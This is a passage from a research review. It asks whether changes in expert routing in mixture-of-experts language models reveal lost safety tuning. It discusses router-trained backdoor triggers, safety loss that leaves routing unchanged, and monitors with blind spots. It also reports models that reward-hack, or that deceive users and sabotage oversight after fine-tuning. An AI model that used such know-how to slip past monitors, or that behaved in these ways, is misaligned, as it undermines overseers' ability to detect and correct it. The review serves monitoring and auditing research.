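| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 127 | 6.2% |

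In each layer of OLMoE, then, a hidden state can change along 1,985 directions without affecting that layer's expert choices.

### Why the count doesn't settle the matter

Some directions matter much more than others. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* found that routers tend to put their largest weights on the largest numbers in the hidden state, with an average correlation of about 0.6 across six models. A simple classifier that used only the largest 2 per cent predicted the top-ranked expert 38 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 1 to 4 per cent for a random 2 per cent. The visible directions may therefore contain far more of the variation than would be expected from how few there are.

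The directions visible to a router aren't simply the main directions of variation. For each router, Labzin and colleagues took the same number of high-variance directions as visible ones and tried to recover the expert choices from them. In OLMoE they recovered 67 per cent of the chosen experts, compared with almost 100 per cent from the router's own directions. In a small Phi model, the high-variance directions recovered only 41 per cent.

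For safety, what matters is how much of the refusal signal is visible. If *v* is the refusal direction described earlier and *P* is the projection onto a layer's visible directions, the visible share is

‖*Pv*‖² / ‖*v*‖²

For a random direction in OLMoE, the expected share is 3.1 per cent. A much higher share would mean that the router responds to the refusal signal more than the count implies. The calculation takes little compute and would be more informative than the count.

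A change to the hidden state that doesn't affect one router can still affect the next, because attention and experts alter the hidden state between routers and each router responds to different directions. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, the part of the hidden state that doesn't affect one layer's router predicted the next layer's top expert with about 65 to 75 per cent accuracy, compared with about 35 per cent for the part that does. Zhang and colleagues note in *RARE* that holding the scores constant at one layer doesn't guarantee that they stay constant at later layers.

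If a difference between two models stayed unaltered in the hidden state from the first layer to the last, the router in every layer would have a chance to respond to it. OLMoE's 16 routers could together respond to at most 16 × 63 = 1,008 directions, about half of the total. Mixtral's 32 routers could respond to at most 224, or 5 per cent. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 routers with up to 127 directions each, enough in principle to cover all 2,048. These are upper limits because routers in different layers may respond to some of the same directions. They suggest that a comparison of routes should include every layer, and that it is less likely to work on Mixtral than on a model with many experts.

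Routing scores can change visibly while the chosen experts stay the same. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selection can't change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the last expert chosen and the first one left out. In case B of the earlier example, that gap was 0.02, so a shift of just over 0.01 could swap two experts. In case A it was 1.0, so shifts below 0.5 could not change the selection. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and one score in case A moved by 0.9 without changing the selection. For tokens with wide gaps, a change can therefore show up in the routing weights but not in expert overlap.

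### Experts altered, routers frozen

Zhang and colleagues report in *RASET* that changing only a few experts, with every router frozen, can make models stop refusing many harmful requests. They measured routing on the same prompts before and after the change.

| Prompts | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Experts kept, of the top 8 | Experts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.0811 | 5.66 | 2.34 |
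| Coding | 0.0288 | 7.03 | 0.97 |
| Translation | 0.0356 | 7.10 | 0.90 |

Zhang and colleagues call this routing highly stable because a change of topic has a much larger effect. But the divergence for harmful prompts was 2.3 to 2.8 times as large as for the other two kinds, and about 2.5 times as many of their experts changed. The two measures agree here, although they didn't always agree in the comparisons within a single model.

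"Stable" also seems too strong a word for routing on the harmful prompts. After the experts were altered, 5.66 of the eight selected experts stayed the same. In the unaltered models that Zhang and colleagues tested, refusals of different harmful prompts shared between 5.34 and 6.71 experts. By that measure, altering the experts changed the routes about as much as changing the request did. The divergences give a less clear comparison because they ranged from 0.03 to 0.35 for refusals of different prompts.

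The averages may also hide where routes changed. Altering experts can affect routes only in later layers, so every layer up to and including the first altered one adds zeros to the average. If the first altered expert were halfway through the model, the average shift in the later layers would be about twice the figure in the table. Results for each layer would help an auditor, because the first layer where routes differ shows that something changed at or before that layer.

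We can't yet attribute the larger shift on harmful prompts to lost safety. The altered experts may process more of the tokens in harmful prompts, so even a harmless change to them would affect those prompts most. The harmful test prompts also came from the same collection as some of the training data, and a model usually changes most on material like its training data. Giving the same experts the same amount of harmless training would test both explanations. If the shift on harmful prompts were still 2.5 times as large as on the others, the ratio would not be evidence of lost safety.

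Separate figures for each model would also help, because the overlap expected by chance among the top eight experts is 0.5 experts in a model with 128 per layer and 4 in a model with 16. Keeping 5.66 of the eight would be a strong match in the first model and a fairly weak one in the second.

Even with these problems, the ratio is a more promising signal than drift on harmful prompts alone. Any retraining can change which experts a model selects, and the ordinary prompts provide an estimate of that general change from the same two models.

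*RASET* also tests Kim and colleagues' penalty, which is meant to keep the routes of harmful prompts near their original values. The penalty reduced the loss of safety in three models but didn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it protects the routing to the experts but not the experts themselves. This is reasonable, but we would need the routing drift from the same runs to know how well the penalty held the routes.

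Behavior other than refusal can also change while routing stays nearly the same. In *RARE*, changes to hidden states that largely preserved routing raised the average score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions, from 41.0 to 58.6 per cent across six models. Zhang and colleagues designed those changes to preserve routing, so the result shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

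### Routers altered, experts frozen

*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the reverse case. The study froze OLMoE's experts and trained only its routers, on data that linked a trigger in the input to a target behavior. The model was as accurate as before on inputs without the trigger but showed the target behavior on almost all inputs with it.

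In the same study, disabling the expert that was unusually active on triggered inputs reduced the rate of the target behavior from about 99.8 to 23 per cent over eight training runs with different random seeds. Disabling matched control experts had little effect. Most of the reduction came from a single expert in layer 2.

If two models differ only in their routers and process the same prompt, their outputs can differ only if some layer chooses different experts or weights them differently. The first mixture-of-experts layer receives the same hidden state in both models. If it also picks the same experts with the same weights, it produces the same output, so the next layer receives the same hidden state too, and so on to the end of the model.

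A summary of the routes may still miss the change. An audit of a model without the contaminated training found that inputs with the trigger already favored the same expert, although this did not yet determine the model's output. The training seems to have given this existing route more influence. Listing the expert most associated with the trigger before and after training could therefore give the same answer both times, since the difference might be in that expert's weight or in which other experts ran.

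An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has a harder problem, because the argument applies only to prompts that produce a different output. Routes on clean prompts may also change, but they don't have to. With access to both models, the auditor could subtract one router's matrix from the other without running any prompts. This would show that the router had changed, but not which inputs the change affects.

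The study concerns a planted behavior, not the loss of refusals, and training only the routers is unusual. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) describes a geometric coupling between a router and its experts. When a token goes to an expert, training updates both that expert's row in the router and the expert's input weights along the direction of the token's hidden state. Routers and experts therefore tend to change together when training can change every weight. Separating their changes cleanly requires freezing one of them, but freezing routers is common, and Kim and colleagues did so in most of their runs.

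### Safety gained by a change of route

If routing can make a model less safe, it might also make one look safer than it is. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this an alignment shortcut because the experts that used to give unsafe answers are unchanged. The model could give unsafe answers again if something sent prompts back to those experts.

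To test for this, Liang and colleagues trained OLMoE, updating all its weights, to refuse adversarially reworded requests. They then had the trained model process each prompt using the original model's routes, but write its answer using its own. They used another language model to judge whether the answers were harmless.

They did the same with RASA, their alternative method, which first trains selected experts to refuse, with the routers frozen. It then freezes the experts and adjusts the routers so that reworded requests follow routes similar to those of their plain versions. The table gives the share of harmless answers for three kinds of rewording.

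| Kind of rewording | Original model | All weights trained | All weights trained, original routes | RASA | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Second | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Third | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The RASA results show most directly that safety can change greatly while expert selection on the prompt stays the same. On the second kind of rewording, the original model and the RASA model with original routes used the same routes throughout the prompt, but the original model gave harmless answers 10 per cent of the time and the RASA model 96 per cent. The routes were matched only on the prompt, since each model chose its own routes as it wrote its answer. RASA also improved safety and deliberately limits changes in routing, so these results don't show how often models lose safety while their routing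 stays the same.

In a related test, Liang and colleagues returned the selected experts in a RASA model to their original weights, and the share of harmless answers fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Putting those trained experts into the original model raised that model's share from 0.10 to 0.74.

The model with all weights trained fits the shortcut explanation better. Restoring its original routes removed between 51 and 73 per cent of its gain in safety. Liang and colleagues found a similar drop in Mixtral. Kim and colleagues had found that restoring the original routes makes a harmfully fine-tuned model safer. In both cases, restoring the routes moved behavior back towards the original model's, which is good evidence that part of training's effect can come from changed routes, whether that effect is good or bad.

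The comparison with RASA isn't quite fair, because training all the weights moved OLMoE's routes 5 to 9 times as far as RASA did, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Restoring the routes was therefore a bigger disturbance. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the weights. The weights moved only 2 to 3 times as far, while the loss of safety was 6 to 12 times as large. A better control would change the trained model's routes by the same amount in a different way and test whether the model became equally unsafe.

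The model with all weights trained also refused between 72 and 100 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, so much of its apparent safety came from refusing most requests, harmful or not. Restoring the original routes may have weakened this general tendency to refuse. Liang and colleagues could check this by measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests with the original routes in place.

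Reworded requests also activated the supposedly unsafe experts only 15 to 18 per cent less often in the trained model than in the original. That is a modest change for the bypass proposed in the shortcut account.

### What the random experts show

Liang and colleagues also trained randomly chosen experts in place of the selected ones. In OLMoE, this worked equally well on the kind of rewording used in training and much better on the others. For example, after training on the first kind, the model with random experts gave harmless answers to 96 per cent of the second kind, compared with 18 per cent for RASA. Training random experts should have worked less well if safety depended on repairing particular ones.

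Training random experts also made OLMoE refuse more harmless requests. Depending on the training data, it refused 34 to 93 per cent of them, compared with 12 to 24 per cent after RASA. Liang and colleagues conclude that random training works mainly by disturbing routes, and count it as further evidence of the shortcut. But they didn't restore the original routes in these models, which would have tested this conclusion. It seems at least as likely that the random experts learned to refuse most requests. In that case the safety gain would come from changes inside the experts, and the result would be evidence against the shortcut.

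In a second control, returning a random set of experts in the RASA model to their original weights reduced the share of harmless answers only to 0.92, compared with 0.31 for the selected set. However, RASA trains only some of the experts, so many of those in a random set had no changes to undo. A fairer control would choose randomly from the experts that RASA had changed.

RASA's selection of experts is also less precise than the term "safety-critical experts" suggests. It picks experts again for each batch of training prompts, based on how much more often they run on successful adversarial prompts than on plain prompts the model refuses. Over all the batches, it picked between 234 and 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, and 86 to 96 per cent of those were in the first four layers. These layers have 256 experts, so RASA picked at least 79 per cent of the experts in them.

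Ranking experts instead by their average over all batches spread the top 128 almost evenly across the 16 layers. Liang and colleagues infer that early experts react strongly to individual prompts. Chance could also contribute, since each batch has only 16 prompts and early layers respond more to particular words. A monitor that tracked a short fixed list of safety-critical experts could easily track the wrong ones, because the list depends on the ranking method, and because training almost any group of experts can change how often the model refuses.

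### Safety in parts the router doesn't choose

Shared experts run on every token, so a record of expert choices can't show whether they are involved in a refusal. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons linked to safety in four models with shared experts. These neurons were somewhat less common in shared experts than in routed ones, with shared-to-routed density ratios of 0.63 in Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.88 in DeepSeekMoE-16B, 0.89 in GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.86 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

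The ratios understate the role of shared experts because most routed experts don't run on any given token. In a layer that runs two shared experts and six routed ones of the same size, a ratio of 0.88 would mean that the shared experts contain 2 × 0.88 / (2 × 0.88 + 6), or about 23 per cent, of the safety-linked neurons in use. The share would be lower if the router sends harmful prompts to experts with more of these neurons than average.

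A neuron's link to safety doesn't prove that refusals depend on it, but Meng and colleagues also trained the shared experts directly. They added small trainable matrices to those experts alone, equal to between 0.06 and 0.25 per cent of each model's parameters. This reduced the success rate of adversarial attacks by up to 60 per cent, while the average score on five capability tests fell by at most 1.4 per cent. So changing weights that the router doesn't control can substantially change a model's safety. Combining this method with one that protects routing worked better than protecting routing alone, as we would expect if the two protect different parts of the model.

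This limitation may matter more in current models than in the ones researchers have studied most. Much of the evidence on routing and safety comes from OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral, which have no shared experts. Meng and colleagues list recent models with shared experts from DeepSeek, Meta, Google and the developers of Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues changed only attention, which also involves no choice of experts. They used ordinary fine-tuning and, unlike *RASET* and *RARE*, did not try to preserve routes. OLMoE became much more harmful, which is probably the best evidence that a large loss of safety can occur with very little change in routing.

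### What routing must show, may show and can miss

Comparing routes can show different things depending on where the weights changed. The table covers the case where an auditor runs the same prompt through both models and compares the routing weights in every layer.

| Weights that changed | Routes on the prompt |
|---|---|
| Routers only, and the model's output on the prompt is different | Must change in at least one layer |
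| Attention | May change in the same layer and in later ones |
| Routed or shared experts before the last layer | May change, but only in later layers |
| Experts in the last layer, or the final matrix that turns hidden states into word scores | Cannot change |

The last row follows from the order of computation, since no router acts after those weights. A model that lost its safety tuning there would select the same experts as before while processing every prompt, then write a different answer. Its expert selection would start to differ only after the answer did, when the change would already be visible in the text.

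Most real fine-tuning belongs in the two middle rows, where routing changed in every experiment that measured it. Altering experts replaced 2.34 of the top eight on harmful prompts, RASA shifted OLMoE's routing by 0.004 to 0.006 nats, and fine-tuning attention shifted it by about 0.001 nats. Safety can therefore change a great deal while most expert choices stay the same, but routing still changed somewhat in these cases.

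## Does the internal change come before the change in text?

Even small changes in routing could be a useful warning if they came early enough. "Early" can mean at an earlier training step than the change in text, before the first word of an answer, or on prompts that the model still answers as it did before. The evidence is uneven across these three cases, and most of it concerns features or hidden states rather than routing.

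### Drift and harmfulness during training

Kim and colleagues found that routing drift and harmfulness rose together during training, but they don't claim that either rose first. The correlations between the two, from 0.898 to 0.993, don't show which rose first, if either did. If drift rose in a straight line over eleven evenly spaced checkpoints in a 500-step run, while harmfulness stayed at zero for 150 steps and then rose in a straight line, the correlation would still be 0.97. With a delay of 250 steps, it would be 0.89. The reported correlations are therefore compatible with drift rising long before harmfulness or at the same time. They are equally compatible with harmfulness rising first, because swapping the two curves doesn't change the correlation.

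The timing also depends on the scale of the drift measure. For small changes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the routing weights. If the weights moved steadily for 500 steps, they would be halfway to their final values at step 250, but the divergence would reach half its final value at about step 354. Plotting the square root of the divergence would move the halfway point back to about step 250 for the same data.

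Drift could also rise before the harmfulness score even if the output probabilities had been changing all along, because drift is above zero as soon as training changes any routing weight, whereas the score can't rise until an answer changes. Kim and colleagues had their models always pick the most likely next token, which delays the score further. In the earlier example, where the probability of refusing falls from 99 to 60 per cent, the score would stay at zero, but a model that sampled its tokens would fail to start with a refusal 40 per cent of the time.

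### How a coarse test creates a lead

A small behavioral test can also make an internal signal appear to change before the text does. Kim and colleagues tracked harmfulness during training with JailbreakBench, and their scores are all whole percentages, as we would expect from a test with 100 prompts. Suppose training raises the true rate of harmful answers from 0 to 1 per cent. A test with 100 answers will still contain no harmful ones 37 per cent of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If one answer is flagged as harmful, that could easily be a mistake by the classifier.

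If the original model gave no harmful answers out of 100, the changed model would have to give at least five out of 100 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold in a one-sided exact test. A changed model with a true harmful-answer rate of 1 per cent would give that many in about 0.3 per cent of tests, and one with a true rate of 5 per cent would do so in only 56 per cent.

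An internal measure is continuous, so it can often detect much smaller changes than a behavioral test can. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers rises by one percentage point every 20 steps, and an internal signal rises in exact proportion. If the signal is clear by step 20 but the behavioral test usually doesn't detect the rise until step 100, the signal appears to lead by 80 steps even though the two changed together.

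Testing more answers reduces this effect. If the true rate of harmful answers is 1 per cent, a sample of 299 independent answers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Recording the probability of a refusal at each checkpoint would help more, because that measure is continuous too.

### A feature that rises with little bad data

The most direct evidence of an internal change that a behavioral test missed comes from a study of model features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's GPT-4o after narrow fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. As with the harmful-advice models described earlier, this training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers scored misalignment on 44 prompts, counting answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

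The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's middle layer. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most in misaligned models, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misalignment. The feature that did so most effectively was usually active on the speech of morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona feature. Weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better.

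They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data.

| Type of data | Share of bad data at which the feature had clearly risen | Misalignment score at that share | Share of bad data at which misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5% (300 examples) | 0% | 75% (4,500 examples) |
| Health advice | 5% (300 examples) | 0% | 25% (1,500 examples) |

The results compare separate training runs, each with a different share of bad data, rather than successive steps of one run. They show that a model can score 0 per cent even when the feature is more active. They don't show that the feature would become more active before misalignment appeared within a single run, or that the model trained on 5 per cent bad data would become misaligned if training continued.

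The feature may respond to small doses of bad advice because strengthening it helps the model predict that advice. When Wang and colleagues strengthened it in the original model, the model became better at predicting all the sets of bad advice and worse at predicting almost all the sets of good advice. Training on each bad example would therefore tend to strengthen the feature a little, long before the combined effect is large enough to change answers to unrelated questions.

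Some of the apparent lead depends on which behavioral test the feature is compared with. When Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviors, the tendency to write insecure code exceeded its normal level at a lower dose than other kinds of misbehavior did, so a developer who tested for it would have had an earlier behavioral warning. Similarly, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests scored 0 per cent on the main misalignment test, although its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model. In more specific tests, it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. The feature reflected an existing change in behavior that the main test didn't cover.

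The feature was also chosen because it rises in misaligned models, and an auditor looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have that advantage. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by ranking features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature came 58th, so an auditor inspecting the top 100 could have found it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists.

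Similar features occur in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that, in four open-weight models, misalignment training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and personas used to get around safety tuning, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. The drop in safety features may be more relevant to lost safety tuning than the rise in persona features, but their comparison doesn't establish which change comes first.

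Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on bad data had about the same effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. So the persona results show that internal signals can be more sensitive than a behavioral test, but a feature that tracks refusal might behave differently.

### Sudden transitions and alarms during training

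Some researchers have looked for a sudden internal transition that marks the start of misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this idea by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They trained small add-on matrices and saved them every five steps. If *v*ₜ is a vector of add-on weights at step *t*, their measure is

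cos(*v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ, *v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ)

The value is −1 if training continues in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction, so a sudden turn appears as a spike. Rao and colleagues saw a spike at about step 200 of the first phase but none in the two later phases. These turns didn't consistently coincide with changes in behavior, so a monitor that relied on spikes could miss a later behavioral change.

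This evidence comes from only one model, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* objects that this kind of similarity evidence is correlational and lacks a baseline for chance. The behavioral results were also fragile. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then resist further misalignment, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the recovered model could become misaligned again. They also found no strong effect on a standard set of harmful requests, which is another reason not to treat emergent misalignment as a loss of refusals.

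A more successful monitor comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. It works in four steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, give the model instructions that express or contradict each of seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The average difference in hidden states gives one direction per trait.
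2. Every ten training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the hidden states at the last prompt token.
3. Measure how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions since training began.
4. Use those seven numbers to estimate the current rate of misaligned answers, and raise an alarm if the estimate exceeds 6 per cent.

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four dense models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across 468 test checkpoints, the monitor missed 1.8 per cent of those with a measured misalignment rate above 6 per cent and flagged 2.0 per cent of the rest. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where the measured rate crossed 6 per cent.

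Most of those 20 alarms probably gave no lead time. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous and 251 safe, so a false-positive rate of 2.0 per cent means the monitor flagged about five safe checkpoints. Any alarm before the crossing falls on a checkpoint that still counts as safe. If all these figures describe the same version of the monitor, at most about five runs had an early alarm, and in the other 15 or so the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the crossing.

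We should expect this from a monitor trained to estimate the current rate of misalignment, since a perfect one would raise the alarm exactly when that rate crosses the threshold. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run a more compute-intensive behavioral test. The monitor is useful even without advance warning, because a developer could check many more checkpoints with it.

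Their results also suggest a problem for any monitor that reduces drift to one number. In two fine-tuning runs on Llama, the hidden states moved about equally far along the main direction of drift, but one model gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time and the other 29.2 per cent. The full set of seven measurements could distinguish the two models. Routing drift is also a single number, and it increases even when the fine-tuning is harmless.

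When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of small add-on matrices, drift levelled off by step 10 in all four models. An internal change this early may well come before the change in behavior, but once the drift has levelled off, its size no longer shows how close the model is to becoming misaligned.

A study would give better evidence on timing if it tracked internal measures and behavior through the same training run and compared them with a matched run on harmless data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists this as future work for its measures of how a model represents personas. Kim and colleagues have already collected much of the data needed to do this for routing.

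### Before the first word of an answer

The model always selects experts for a prompt's last token before it writes the answer, so the timing alone is not evidence that routing warns of a change in the text. Routing is useful as a warning only if it predicts the answer better than the total probability the model assigns, at the same token, to words that usually begin a refusal.

We can test this by comparing two predictions for each prompt:

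log-odds of a harmful answer = *a* + *b* ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

log-odds of a harmful answer = *a* + *b* ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) + *c* *r*

Here *q* is the probability of starting with a refusal, *r* is a routing measure such as drift, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to one set of prompts. If the second formula doesn't predict the answers to new prompts better than the first, the routing measure adds nothing useful. Kim and colleagues' correlations can't show whether it does, because they compare averages at different checkpoints, not individual prompts.

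An internal signal could do better than *q* in some cases. A model may start with a refusal and then comply, or start neutrally and refuse later. Yeo and colleagues' models started neutrally and refused later once they had learned to state the intent behind a request first. Information about harm may also be clearer before the model narrows its hidden state to a choice of next word.

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the last possibility. They took 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed mainly in one key word. They copied hidden states from the harmful prompt into the model's processing of the harmless one, a few layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused. Apart from the key word itself, the effect was strongest at the tokens just after it, in the middle layers. It then weakened and recovered only partly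 at the last token.

Kim and colleagues measured routing only at the last token, so they may have missed the position where a change would be clearest. Measuring routing just after the key word would be a simple extension. However, Hu and colleagues studied a small dense model, and the pattern may differ in a mixture-of-experts model.

Hu and colleagues used this finding to build a detector that uses hidden states from many prompt positions in a selected range of layers. They tested it on three dense models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. It detected more than 85 per cent of one kind of adversarial prompt and more than 97 per cent of another, though they had not deliberately trained it on either kind. XSTest's harmless prompts are meant to look harmful, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary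 requests would probably be lower.

These are good results for detecting harmful requests, but detecting a loss of safety tuning is a different task. The detector works partly because signs of a harmful request can remain in the hidden states even when the model fails to refuse. If further training weakened refusal but left those signs intact, the detector might give the same output before and after, so it would still be useful for blocking requests but wouldn't reveal that the model had changed.

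In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) separated harmful prompts from harmless ones without training a detector. At several layers, they converted the hidden state at each prompt token directly into probabilities for the next word and calculated their entropy, which is high when the model is uncertain. They then measured whether entropy tended to rise or fall over the prompt. This trend distinguished the two kinds of prompt better than average entropy did, and worked best in the middle layers. On harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma, so the direction that indicates harm has to be set separately for each model.

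Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether the prompts led to harmful answers, so their results can't show whether the trend predicts behavior better than *q* does. The Llama and Gemma versions they list are also pretrained models, which lack the safety tuning of the chat versions. A signal already present without safety tuning probably reflects the wording or subject of the prompt, and there is no particular reason to expect it to disappear when safety tuning is lost.

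A monitor can also read hidden states while the model is writing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. The internal signal often appeared early in the model's written reasoning and persisted, so a monitor could raise an alarm well before the final answer. But the model has already written some text by then. A fair comparison would add a second monitor that reads only the reasoning written so far, and test which monitor detects the problem first.

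None of these detectors uses expert choices. The nearest equivalent is Siddiky's comparison of harmful and harmless prompts in Mixtral, where expert use was most selective in layers 8 to 15, roughly the middle of the model. The hidden-state studies found their strongest signals at a similar depth. But Mixtral used most of the same experts for both groups of prompts, and Siddiky didn't test whether the differences predicted which answers would be harmful.

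### When the answers have not changed

An auditor would benefit most from a signal that appears on prompts the original and fine-tuned models still answer in the same way. The toxic persona feature comes closest to this. Wang and colleagues measured changes in its activity by running the same conversations through both models, so different wording can't explain the rise at 5 per cent bad data. But a score of 0 per cent means only that the test found no misaligned answers. The answers, or the probabilities behind them, may still have differed.

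Features can also change after the text does. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice for 35 steps. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5 per cent, but the toxic persona feature remained more active than in the original model. This could mean that the model would become misaligned again more easily, or it could be a false alarm. Retraining the recovered model and the original on the same small dose of bad data would help to show which.

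Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned models could provide a direct test for routing. After training on summaries and harmful samples, OLMoE answered 62 per cent of the harmful test requests unsafely and 38 per cent safely. The reported routing drift is an average over all these requests. If drift were just as large on the requests answered safely, it would be a sign that the model had changed but a poor guide to which requests it would answer unsafely.

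Researchers could also use the same models to test whether drift gives a warning during training. They could take a checkpoint from the middle of the run, select the requests that the model still refuses, and check whether those with the most drift are the ones it later answers. All the requests would be compared at the same training step, so a general rise in drift over training couldn't produce the result. Drift would again need to predict the change better than the probability of starting with a refusal, which may already have fallen on the requests that are about to change.

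A difference in routing between two models that give the same answer doesn't by itself show a hidden loss of safety. Storing a model's weights at lower precision also changes some expert choices, and harmless fine-tuning shifts the routing weights. An auditor would need to find a difference that is larger than these effects or follows a different pattern.

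## How a detector based on expert selection would be validated

A detector based on expert selection would run the same prompts through an original model and a changed copy, and flag the copy if its routes differ in a way that suggests lost safety tuning. None of the routing studies has tested such a detector from start to finish, but several have done parts of the work, and studies of other auditing tools have done more. Validation would mainly involve running the detector on many copies whose condition the tester already knows and counting its mistakes.

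### Copies that are known to be less safe

Validation should use copies of the model whose safety has been reduced to different degrees and by different methods (harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning that reduces safety as a side effect, and direct edits to the weights). A detector built on one method might detect only that method, and one tested only on extreme cases might miss mild ones.

Kim and colleagues have already built much of such a set for another purpose. They compared their routing penalty with four other ways to protect a model and tried three settings for three of them. This gave 12 fine-tuned versions of OLMoE for each of two tasks.

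| Protection | Versions per task | Harmfulness, summaries | Harmfulness, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 62 | 64 |
| SafeInstr (adds safe examples to the training data) | 1 | 46 | 41 |
| Antidote (removes weights linked to harmful answers) | 3 | 18 to 45 | 36 to 44 |
| SaLoRA (starts the add-on matrices from safer values) | 3 | 17 to 24 | 25 to 48 |
| SafeDelta (keeps only some of the weight changes) | 3 | 12 to 18 | 33 to 52 |
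| Routing penalty | 1 | 5 | 17 |

All 12 versions trained on summaries learned the task about equally well, scoring between 47.5 and 49.5, but their harmfulness ranged from 5 to 62. A useful detector should rank them roughly by harmfulness. Routing drift may rank them poorly, because the four other protections left substantial drift in the upper layers even when they made the model much safer.

Testers should label each copy by its measured behavior rather than by its training data. Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe, so a detector that flagged those models would be right. The label can also depend on which safety test is used. With the routing penalty, Qwen1.5-MoE's harmfulness after training on summaries fell from 3.0 to 0 on JailbreakBench but rose from 8.7 to 10.0 on HEx-PHI, a second set of harmful requests. We can't tell from these figures whether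 that copy became safer.

The classifier that scores the answers also makes mistakes. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* compared a language-model judge with six human raters on 750 answers and found 85 per cent agreement. When the judge scored 1,200 answers repeatedly, its scores matched 96 to 100 per cent of the time, so repeating the scoring would not have removed most of the disagreement with people. The study also used a separate category for answers that neither refuse nor address the request. A validation needs this category too, because a damaged model that writes nonsense has stopped refusing but is not therefore dangerous.

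### Matched controls

Each less safe copy needs control copies that kept their safety after training with a similar number of steps, a similar learning rate and a similar set of trainable weights.

| Control copy | What a false alarm would suggest |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on harmless general data | The detector measures the amount of training |
| Fine-tuned on a new language or subject | It responds to new subject matter |
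| Compressed, with unchanged behavior | It responds to rounding errors that tip near-ties |
| Given more safety tuning | It responds to any change in how the model handles harmful prompts |

Harmless training can change routes a lot. *AME-TS* (2026) measured this in models that forecast time series, where safety tuning plays no part. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, routing consistency fell from about 0.73 to 0.40 during fine-tuning on a forecasting dataset. Routes were much more stable in a model with the same architecture whose earlier training had guided the router towards recognisable patterns in the data. Language models may behave differently, but the comparison suggests that normal drift depends on how a model learned to route, so testers should measure it separately for each model.

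The location of drift also needs a control, because the larger drift that Kim and colleagues found in OLMoE's upper layers may be unrelated to harmful content. *SAME* (2026), which trains a multimodal model on a series of ordinary tasks, also reports that router drift is weak in early layers and grows stronger in deeper ones. In that model's first layer, all tasks used the experts almost evenly, but by layer 20 different tasks favored different experts. Drift concentrated in the upper layers is therefore poor evidence of lost safety unless it is absent from harmless fine-tunes of the same model.

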